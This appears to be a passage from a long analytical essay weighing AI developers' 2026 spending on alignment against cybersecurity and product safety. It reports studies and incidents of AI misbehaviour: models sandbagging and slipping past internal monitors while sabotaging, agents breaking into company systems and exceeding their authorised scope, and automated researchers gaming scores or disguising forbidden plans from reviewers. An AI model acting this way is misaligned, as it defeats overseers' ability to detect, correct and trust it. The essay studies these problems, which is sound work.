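The first concerns credits, which cost OpenAI less to provide than their price. OpenAI has not published its costs for Daybreak, but Anthropic's costs give some idea. Anthropic spent about 15% of its revenue on compute for paying customers in the first half of 2026. Observer put its gross margin for 2025 at 40%, which implies costs of 60% of revenue. If OpenAI's costs are in that range, a billion dollars of credits would cost it $150 million to $600 million.

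The comparison also needs correcting for duration. Daybreak's credits are meant to last six months. OpenAI has not said when alignment researchers must spend its grant, but one set of projects in the same fund lasts a year, with a possible second year. Spread over one to two years, the $7.5 million grant would come to roughly $0.3 million to $0.6 million a month.

| Basis | Cyber defenders | Alignment researchers | Ratio |
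|---|---|---|---|
| Announced value | $1 billion | $7.5 million | 133 to 1 |
| Cost of providing the credits | $150 million to $600 million | $7.5 million | Between 20 and 80 to 1 |
| The same cost per month | $25 million to $100 million | $0.3 million to $0.6 million | Between 40 and 320 to 1 |

Valuing the credits at cost lowers the ratio, and allowing for duration raises it again. The middle row is the safest to use because nobody knows whether OpenAI will renew either commitment. That row assumes that defenders use all the credits free of charge. If they used only a tenth, the cost would fall to between $15 million and $60 million, or 2 to 8 times the alignment grant.

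In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning AI systems more capable than people, with some of the money coming from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Including the full amount would bring OpenAI's support for alignment researchers to $17.5 million and lower the middle ratio to between 9 and 34 to 1. Including OpenAI's older support for cybersecurity would raise the ratio again, though its $17 million open-source programme is too small to change it much.

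A large gap therefore remains on most assumptions, but it doesn't show how OpenAI ranks the two purposes overall. The company does most of its alignment work itself, and by the earlier estimate it moved $100 million to $1.9 billion of compute to that work in 2026. There are also far more defenders than alignment researchers. Daybreak had 2,000 approved organisations before the pledge, while the September 2025 list included only about 530 people doing technical safety work outside the biggest developers. A billion dollars split among those people would be almost $2 million each, more than most could use well in six months.

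### Why money reaches these purposes more easily

Customers pay for cybersecurity directly. Anthropic's newest security scans use up a customer's ordinary allowance and bring in revenue like any other use of Claude. On the day OpenAI announced its billion-dollar pledge, its partners launched more than 35 commercial products and services built on Daybreak. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* names Cisco and Okta among the companies working on them. The donated credits also have some commercial value to OpenAI, because a free trial for a water utility can turn into a subscription.

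The market also leaves gaps in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) pointed out that many of the organisations that run essential services have long lacked the money and staff to defend themselves. A company can help fill such gaps with credits for a product it already sells. It has no comparable product to give away for alignment, although researchers do use credits to run experiments on its models.

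Security work also produces results that are easy to count. OpenAI reports that its open-source programme had examined 41 projects, found 858 possible flaws and produced 263 repairs, 143 of which the projects' maintainers had accepted. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. Anthropic says its model helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. An executive can show these numbers to a board or a customer. They measure activity better than safety, since a thousand minor repairs may matter less than fixing one flaw that an attacker was about to exploit. Still, alignment researchers have no measure as simple. If an experiment finds no sign of deception, the model may be honest or the test may have been too weak.

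The same difference appears in Amodei's proposals for new laws. According to Deutscher, Amodei suggests that auditors stage a mock cyberattack to check that a developer protects its model weights. The result is fairly clear, because the auditors either reach the weights or don't. For safety practices more broadly, he relies on evaluators who work inside the company and judge what they see.

Courts make some product safety failures expensive because the victims are easy to identify. A family can sue over advice a chatbot gave their child, using the conversation as evidence. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but he doesn't think liability is enough to ensure safety without regulation. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees because the incentives aren't aligned. One reason is that a company can't pay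 more in damages than it owns, so if a misaligned system did enough harm to bankrupt its developer, damages would cover only part of the loss. Lawsuits also come after the harm, which may be too late in the worst cases.

Liability can encourage a company to classify misalignment as something else. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test rather than misaligned goals, and later backed away from that explanation. A wrong setting is easier to fix, and to explain to customers, than a model with the wrong objectives, so a company may spend its money on the setting.

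### Alignment research that customers pay for

Some of these incentives favor alignment. Businesses want models that follow instructions, and they lose money when an agent deletes the wrong files or claims to have finished a job it hasn't done. Coding is one of Anthropic's most important markets, and a programmer who catches Claude faking a test result may switch to a competitor. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to study reward hacking. This research belongs in the strict count even though OpenAI and Anthropic would probably fund much of it if nobody worried about catastrophe.

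Reputation can add to the pressure. Amodei says many people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Almost every time a few have done so, he says, those companies have become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers sometimes have the same effect. His evidence is his own experience as an employer, and Mowshowitz points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices even if those practices didn't decide their choice.

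The commercial argument is strongest for faults that customers can see. A business notices when an agent ignores an instruction, and its complaints help the developer fix the fault. It can't easily notice that a model behaves well only while someone is watching, so a developer may satisfy its customers by training away the visible faults without removing this hidden one. Research on the hidden fault has fewer likely buyers, though the break-ins of 2026 may have created some by giving companies good reason to ask whether an AI agent would stay within the environment it was assigned.

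## Whether the funded work reaches the problem

A project can belong in the strict count and still do little about misalignment. For example, a developer might fund research on deception and end up with a model that deceives people as often as before but passes more of the company's tests. The value of alignment work depends on whether it changes a model's objectives or only its behavior under observation, whether the effect lasts as models become more capable, and whether outsiders can check it.

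### Aims and observed behaviour

Researchers mostly have to infer a model's objectives from its behaviour, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work that faced this problem. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts task-relevant information. OpenAI then trained two models to reason about rules against scheming before they acted. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

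OpenAI warned that the models might also have become better at recognising when they were being tested. A thirtyfold fall could therefore mean that the models' aims had changed, that they recognised more of the tests, or both.

One remedy is to measure both how models behave in a test and whether they can distinguish it from real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, where they had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. A low rate of sabotage is more reassuring in a model that can't tell a test from real use.

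Monitoring is useful if it catches misaligned behaviour in time to limit the harm, and keeps doing so when the next model is better at hiding such behaviour. It would be unfair to judge monitoring by whether it changes a model's aims, because it isn't meant to.

### OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On one internal computer-use test, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra. OpenAI ran its computer-use tests in realistic browsing and workplace settings, where a misaligned model might make an unauthorised purchase or get around a control.

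OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports another comparison, based on simulations of more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. That is a smaller improvement than the 82% fall on the computer-use test, but probably a better guide to ordinary work at OpenAI, because the tasks came from its staff.

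A lower rate does not guarantee fewer incidents. If people gave Astra 5.5 times as many tasks as they had given Sol, and the tasks resembled those in the computer-use test, the number of misaligned outcomes would be the same.

OpenAI says it made changes throughout training, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Those stages shape a model's objectives, so there is some reason to think the improvement isn't limited to behavior in tests. But Astra is harder to check than Sol. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage.

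Those results mostly show what Astra can do when told to, rather than what it does without being told to. OpenAI also found no sign that the model was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. Still, a model that can underperform undetected could mislead the people who test its alignment. Transformer reported that Marcus Williams of OpenAI was "very worried" that Astra was already underperforming on safety tasks it didn't like. His worry is not a measurement, but he works on the monitoring that is supposed to catch such behaviour.

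A simple calculation shows how the two changes might balance. Suppose, purely for illustration, that OpenAI's monitors missed 10% of Sol's misaligned outcomes on the computer-use test. Then 1.9% of all outcomes would be both misaligned and undetected. Astra would do as badly if the monitors missed about 55% of its misaligned outcomes. This calculation treats all misaligned outcomes as equally serious, but a model would have most reason to hide its most serious ones, so the overall rate could look good even if the monitors missed many of those.

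In late September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had singled out staying within scope as an improvement in GPT-6 Astra. Either the improvement did not fully carry over to the newer model, or it was not enough for what that model could do.

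The decision also counts in OpenAI's favour, because its tests found a fault and the company gave up a release. The tests could find the fault because it appeared during testing, but a model that stayed within its scope only during tests would have passed.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

If models can do alignment research themselves, a given budget will buy much more of it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this with agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked at once on each of ten alignment failures. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and submitted its code to a monitoring model for approval. It then trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents repeated these steps for up to 48 hours and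 could read one another's findings.

The table describes the ten failures and sorts them by the three purposes.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Likely purpose of fixing it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Says under pressure what it privately knows to be false | Misalignment |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain needless advantage | Misalignment |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal rather than doing what the user wants | Misalignment |
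| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user | Misalignment or product safety |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Misalignment or product safety |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source does not support | Product safety |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes | Product safety |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Product safety |
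| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Product safety |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | Cybersecurity |

Only three of the ten "alignment failures" clearly fit the definition of misalignment used here. Sycophancy and concealed uncertainty also fit if the model has learned to please a grader, but a company would want to fix both anyway.

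Success had a precise meaning. For each failure, the agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The score for a method was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

If a model answered honestly 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, training closed half the gap to 100%. The agents maximised the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which penalises uneven progress. With two benchmarks, closing 64% of the gap on one and 16% on the other gives a score of 32%, compared with an ordinary average of 40%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge,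 mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

The top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents never saw, but these methods did not eliminate the failures. In extra runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap on the benchmarks it was optimizing for.

The best evidence that training changed more than test scores comes from Petri, an automated auditing tool that tests models in adversarial conversations. The main experiments did not use Petri to optimise or select methods, yet models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. This suggests a general change in behaviour, but it cannot rule out hidden objectives, because Petri also assesses a model by what it says and does.

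There is less evidence on whether the gains hold in more capable models. They held when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, but the original models had only about 2 to 7 billion weights, and frontier models are generally far larger. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training in which OpenAI's agents learned to probe the limits of their tools.

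A smaller experiment came closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received some but not most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. But this experiment used Petri for both the target and the final score, so it was no longer an independent test.

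Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best methods beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents because each researcher had at most eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 scored methods. But an agent cost far less per hour, about $4 compared with the $150 paid to each researcher.

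The monitors found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In other cases, agents copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan from the model reviewing it. None of these methods became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and one that tried harder might have succeeded.

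A deeper objection is that benchmarks exist only for failures people already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research involves vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Even without trying to sabotage the work, agents could make systematic errors on these tasks that neither people nor other agents notice, and the developer would become confident in a model that was not aligned. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and claim success only on well-characterised failures. Their results therefore support automating the repair of known faults more than automating the search for hidden objectives.

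Outsiders can check much of the study, because Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks and used models whose weights are public. They can't check the experiment on Claude Opus 4.8, which requires an unreleased version of the model.

### Looking for hidden objectives inside a model

Interpretability could show a model's aims more directly than its behaviour does. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that graded it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could not see the model's weights or training data, failed.

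*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) made the problem larger and harder, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. The researchers also trained the models not to confess when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools.

Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that questioned the model without examining its internals. Several tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent find the hidden behaviour. The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and how hard they had trained the model to conceal it.

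These results give reason to doubt that interpretability funding has already produced a reliable detector of hidden objectives. They are less informative about how common such objectives are, because the researchers deliberately put them in the models. An objective that emerges in ordinary training might leave different traces. But the models are public, so other groups can try better tools on them and compare the results.

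### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outside groups tested frontier models before 2026, but developers controlled much of what those groups could publish. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version with fewer restrictions. It also signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models and decided which non-public details METR could disclose.

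Tests of this kind answer narrow questions. An entry dated July 9 in Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with. Within four days, agents running on several OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face. The incident shows that a reassuring result on one form of misalignment implies little about another. It does not contradict Apollo's finding, which was only a comparison between models and covered only catastrophic scheming.

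On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside groups. "Embedded" means that assessors work inside the company for a period rather than testing a finished model from outside. The groups are Apollo, METR, Goodfire (an interpretability company) and Transluce, which will examine OpenAI's own tests.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
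|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets priorities within that run; OpenAI has not yet settled the scope of a broader assessment of its monitors |
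| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after post-training | Six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

Three of these assessments address the weaknesses described above. Apollo will look at whether training rewarded subversion, whether models attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. METR can compare versions of a model from different points in the same training run, which could show whether misbehaviour grew over time. Transluce may find that OpenAI's tests cover too few situations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI offering access to source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

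Assessors still have less access than Sam Altman promised in September, when he said it would be like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale said that none of them can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work, and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees at all (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's assessors can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved, and they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

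Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of the assessment teams. It also noted that OpenAI acknowledged METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

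The rules on publication are more balanced than those on access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers would at least know about the gap. However, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the most capable ones.

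Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He also quoted Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired. Balesni said that in his last week there he saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and he could not see why they had to after Altman's public promise. Balesni may have a grievance against the company, but his account fits the terms that OpenAI and Apollo published.

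Companies and assessors could also disagree about when to publish findings. In September, OpenAI set out seven principles for assessors, one of which gives a company time to fix problems before the assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is normal practice for security flaws, where early publication helps attackers. The case for delay is weaker when a finding concerns a model's objectives, because the problem may have no quick fix and the public may need to know about it.

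Even with better access, assessors would have trouble analyzing all the records reliably. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had so many records to examine that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Assessors with full access to a company's training records would have even more to analyze.

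### Grades for existential safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), by contrast, assesses companies' plans and practices. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. Companies scored lowest in the existential safety category, which has four indicators and covers preparation for AI that people might lose control of.

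| Company | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D | C |
| Meta | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The reviewers gave companies credit for some constructive efforts, including Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring, but called them "entirely inadequate". They also objected that "detection is not prevention" and advised Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as interpretability and detection. This criticism matters for the strict count because monitoring can use a lot of compute without improving a model's aims. Detection is still useful, though, since OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra's fault by testing and then prevented the model's release.

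The grades are expert opinions rather than measurements of how models behave. The experts relied mainly on public material, which favours companies that publish a lot. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. All four received an F for existential safety, but so did Meta and Z.ai, which did answer. The institute also campaigns against the risks it asks the panel to grade, and some panel members are prominent critics of the industry.

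Another limit of the index is that the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the grades don't account for the Hugging Face incident, Astra, the staff transfers that followed, or the embedded assessments. They are best read as a judgement that, before the summer, even the leading companies had no convincing plan for controlling much more capable systems.

### Whether present methods can work

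OpenAI's chief scientist reached a similar conclusion in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards, and he wants governments to make those standards mandatory.

Pachocki's reasoning is that rewarding good behaviour during reinforcement learning works well on average but depends on how many situations the training covers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, kept to a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits they should have inferred from their training.

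Developers can also use pretraining data to encourage good values. Pachocki worries that later training on very hard goals may teach a model to distort its reasoning until the forbidden action seems acceptable. The model's conduct could then get worse while its stated values looked unchanged. Chen and colleagues did not test this kind of training pressure.

OpenAI has checked whether either method has worked mainly by reading models' reasoning, and Pachocki says it can rely on this less and less. Models now mix private reasoning with messages to people and other models, which developers have to supervise. They are also better at controlling their reasoning and can do more of it without writing it down. He thinks researchers may find remedies, including monitors with direct access to a model's internal activity.

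Pachocki's judgement carries weight because he can see unpublished results and has little obvious reason to belittle his own company's research. But he also has an interest in rules that would bind competitors. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, noted that on the same day OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work. Pachocki defends further development on the grounds that the world needs stronger, aligned models to protect it from dangerous ones. That argument can justify some further development, but it is weaker if the defensive models are themselves hard to monitor.

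David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for more than three years and most recently led its work on safety transparency, blames the company's habits more than its methods. He explained his departure in The Atlantic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he argued that OpenAI fixes problems only after they appear, and that this approach guarantees failures. He cited the Hugging Face incident and a later one in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He wants AI companies to learn from aviation and nuclear power, where several independent protections must fail before a disaster happens.

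According to ITPro, California's attorney general has made a related accusation in a lawsuit, listing 80 incidents that allegedly showed a loss of control at OpenAI and blaming a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. These are one side's claims, but if the number is roughly right, Robinson's account does not rest on one spectacular case.

In response, OpenAI defends both layered safeguards and gradual deployment. It treats alignment as the main protection and calls the rapid detection and containment of misaligned actions "a second layer of defense". The company used to picture artificial general intelligence arriving in a single leap, but *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a series of increasingly capable systems. If that is right, experience with each system can help make the next one safer, and delaying the use of today's models would also delay those lessons.

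Layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons. If a model misbehaves in 1 task in 100 and a monitor independently misses 1 case in 100, harm gets through in 1 task in 10,000. But a model that misbehaves in pursuit of its own objectives and can evade the monitor can defeat both protections at once. A network barrier that does not depend on the model's honesty adds more protection than another monitor reading the same written reasoning.

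Robinson's comparison with aviation partly supports OpenAI's position, because many aviation rules came from crashes. But the world survived every crash, and Robinson argues that an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than a nuclear meltdown, so the industry should not wait to learn from one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and so cannot choose the objectives those systems end up with. Training rewards behaviour, and many different objectives can produce the same behaviour. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who had children but also produced people who use contraception. They argue that a system much more intelligent than people would pursue whatever objectives it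 had acquired, and that people would not get a second attempt if those objectives were wrong.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, a fatal failure would come from a system that people could not correct, and Astra's better scores are not evidence that the methods would work on one. Every test so far has involved systems that people can still correct. On this view, most of the work in the strict count is aimed at the right problem but cannot solve it in time, and Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

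There are good objections to this. Developers, unlike evolution, can inspect a model, change its training and try again, and the methods that Chen and colleagues tested carried over to situations outside their training benchmarks. Capabilities may also grow gradually enough that some failures are serious but survivable warnings, as the Hugging Face incident was. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that gradual progress can still end in a system that behaves well only until it no longer has to.

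The disagreement is largely about whether weaker systems fail in similar ways to how stronger ones would. If they do, OpenAI can learn from agents that cheat on tests and models that exceed their authority. If the dangerous failure is a model that successfully hides its objectives, deployment may produce few warnings, and Astra's greater ability to evade monitoring matters more than its lower rate of misaligned outcomes.

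## Whether the share is too small

A small share of spending can be the right one. A problem may deserve little money because it is unlikely, because other work already covers it, or because nobody knows how to use more money well. The argument that alignment research gets too little therefore rests on four premises:

1. Misalignment can cause harm that cybersecurity and product safety work would not prevent.
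2. The harm is likely enough, or large enough, to matter now.
3. Present spending is small relative to that harm.
4. More money would buy progress.

Most critics reject only one or two of these, and their alternatives depend on which ones they reject. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, reject only the fourth, so they want to halt AI development rather than increase the research budget.

### Harm that other safety work would miss

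Security measures mostly keep intruders out, but a misaligned model may already have authorized access. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) gives the example of coding assistants, which already write a substantial share of the world's software. Future assistants could plant weaknesses in that software and exploit them later. The paper also describes how people could lose control without any plot by the AI, if competition leads companies to give it important jobs and stop paying people to check its decisions.

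The main objection is that containment and monitoring limit the harm a model can do, whatever its objectives. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that people can keep control of AI with familiar engineering methods such as restricted permissions, audits and fail-safes, even if alignment is imperfect. Mowshowitz, who thinks the long-term danger is very serious, still grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects.

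OpenAI instead concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It expects alignment to matter more as models get wider access in real use. A model cut off from the internet can't manage a customer's live database, so strict containment is most limiting where the model is most useful. OpenAI also tests its barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. This is a sensible test, but a later model may find a route these models missed.

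The strict count already includes control research and the monitoring of agents' own conduct. Someone convinced by the containment objection therefore has a reason to move money toward that work and away from attempts to change what models pursue, but not necessarily to spend less overall.

### How likely and how large the harm is

The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence that misalignment matters now. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a test in May. It guessed passwords in one case and found passwords and other credentials in a public repository in the other two. Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models when it reviewed 141,000 test runs. That suggests such events are rare, though many of those runs may have given the model no chance to reach a real company. All six break-ins happened during tests, and none came close to a catastrophe.

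Estimates of the risk of catastrophic harm are only opinions. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Researchers who build AI have no proven skill at forecasting its effects on society. But a 5% chance would be far too high to ignore, and if that estimate were ten times too high, the chance would still be 1 in 200.

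Some people think the risk is overstated. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware. He said that if AI experiments have become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", and he pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies already face for rogue agents. Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train these models, so Huang has a large financial interest in how the risk is judged.

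Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument. They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the major AI risks, partly because people won't let a system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, and a system with bizarre goals would fail those earlier trials. This is a good reason to doubt scenarios in which a company puts an untested system in charge of a factory. The argument applies less well to a model that behaves well only during trials, or to agents like those in July, which took access nobody had given them.

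Amodei objects to treating the risk as a fixed probability, like a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He thinks developers can make the risks very small by making the right choices. If so, a low estimate of the risk may already assume a lot of safety work, and using that estimate to justify cutting the work would be a mistake.

Others accept that misalignment is a problem but would put present harms first. In March 2023 the researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender and two co-authors responded to a widely signed call for a pause in AI development by arguing that harms already exist and come from the people and companies deploying AI. Since then, families have sued chatbot makers over suicides, and criminals have used AI in attacks. A developer can check whether a safeguard helped people facing these harms, but nobody can check whether a grant in 2026 prevented a disaster in 2035.

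Bengio and colleagues reply that the choice between present and future harms is "not a question of either/or", because the two often have similar causes and remedies. That is true of a model that flatters its users or fakes its results, but it is less helpful to a manager who must choose which of two problems to assign to their only engineer. A stronger reply is that a company can take extra money for alignment from its much larger budget for making models more capable, without cutting security or product safety.

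### Spending compared with the risk

Jones, an economist at Stanford, has made the most explicit attempt to work out how much spending the risk justifies. He treats AI risk as governments treat other threats to life. US agencies value an average American life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per head. His simplest formula is:

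spending on reducing the risk ÷ all other consumption = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life

He assumes that spending 1% more would lower the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level, an effectiveness of 0.01. He sets the risk at 1% over two decades and values a remaining life at 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP.

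His fuller model puts the best level of spending at 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade under its central assumptions, and at 8.3% if the risk is half as large. In most of the scenarios he tried, spending at least 1% was justified, even with no value placed on future generations. One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion. The earlier rough estimates for donors, the compute OpenAI moved and a full year of Anthropic's compute add up to about $0.7 billion to $3.2 billion of alignment spending in 2026. That leaves out salaries and several large companies, but even ten times the high estimate would be only about a ninth of $290 billion.

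The comparison has two serious weaknesses. Jones's risk includes terrorists using AI to make a virus, so the same money would also need to cover biosecurity and other defences. His answer also depends heavily on the untested assumption that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the risk that money can reduce. With his other central assumptions and a simplified version of his formula, the best amount to spend falls to zero if a year's GDP would eliminate less than about a sixth of that reducible risk. Jones finds that spending isn't worthwhile when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Present spending is tiny compared with the possible loss, but whether it is too small depends on what more money would achieve.

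### Researchers, access and ideas

Bengio and colleagues argue for more research partly because people have done comparatively little work on many of the problems. In a neglected field, the easier discoveries may not have been made yet. They say they don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time. Mowshowitz is more doubtful. He thinks Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that good engineering and moderate caution can bring the risk down to an acceptable level.

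A more practical objection is that researchers and good ideas are scarcer than money. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects employees of AI developers to become very rich when their companies go public, and finds that only a few groups in Washington could use their donations. He warns that giving too narrowly and visibly could provoke opposition to AI safety itself. Leicht is writing about political advocacy, and a weak technical grant is less likely to provoke opposition. But it still takes up the time of grantmakers, who are already short of it, and of people who could be supervising better work.

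Frontier developers face this limit less than donors do, because they already employ many of the people they need, as Anthropic's transfers showed. Transferred engineers won't all be good at alignment research, and moving them takes time away from product work. But a company that can find 100 engineers within months can't easily claim that there is nobody to hire.

A foundation can pay an outside researcher's salary, but only the developer can let that person study an unreleased model or its training records. More grants without more access would mostly support theory and experiments on public models. That work has some value, but it can't replace studying the systems that worry people most.

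More computing power won't make up for missing ideas either. Bengio and colleagues say that developers can't solve these problems just by training bigger models with more compute, though they can often increase capability that way. But some alignment experiments and much of the monitoring need a lot of compute, so a larger share would help there first.

### Alignment work that speeds up AI

Some alignment research makes AI more capable, which could make the danger arrive sooner. The usual example is training on human feedback, which helped turn language models into popular products. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, has argued that it had little effect on the overall pace of AI development.

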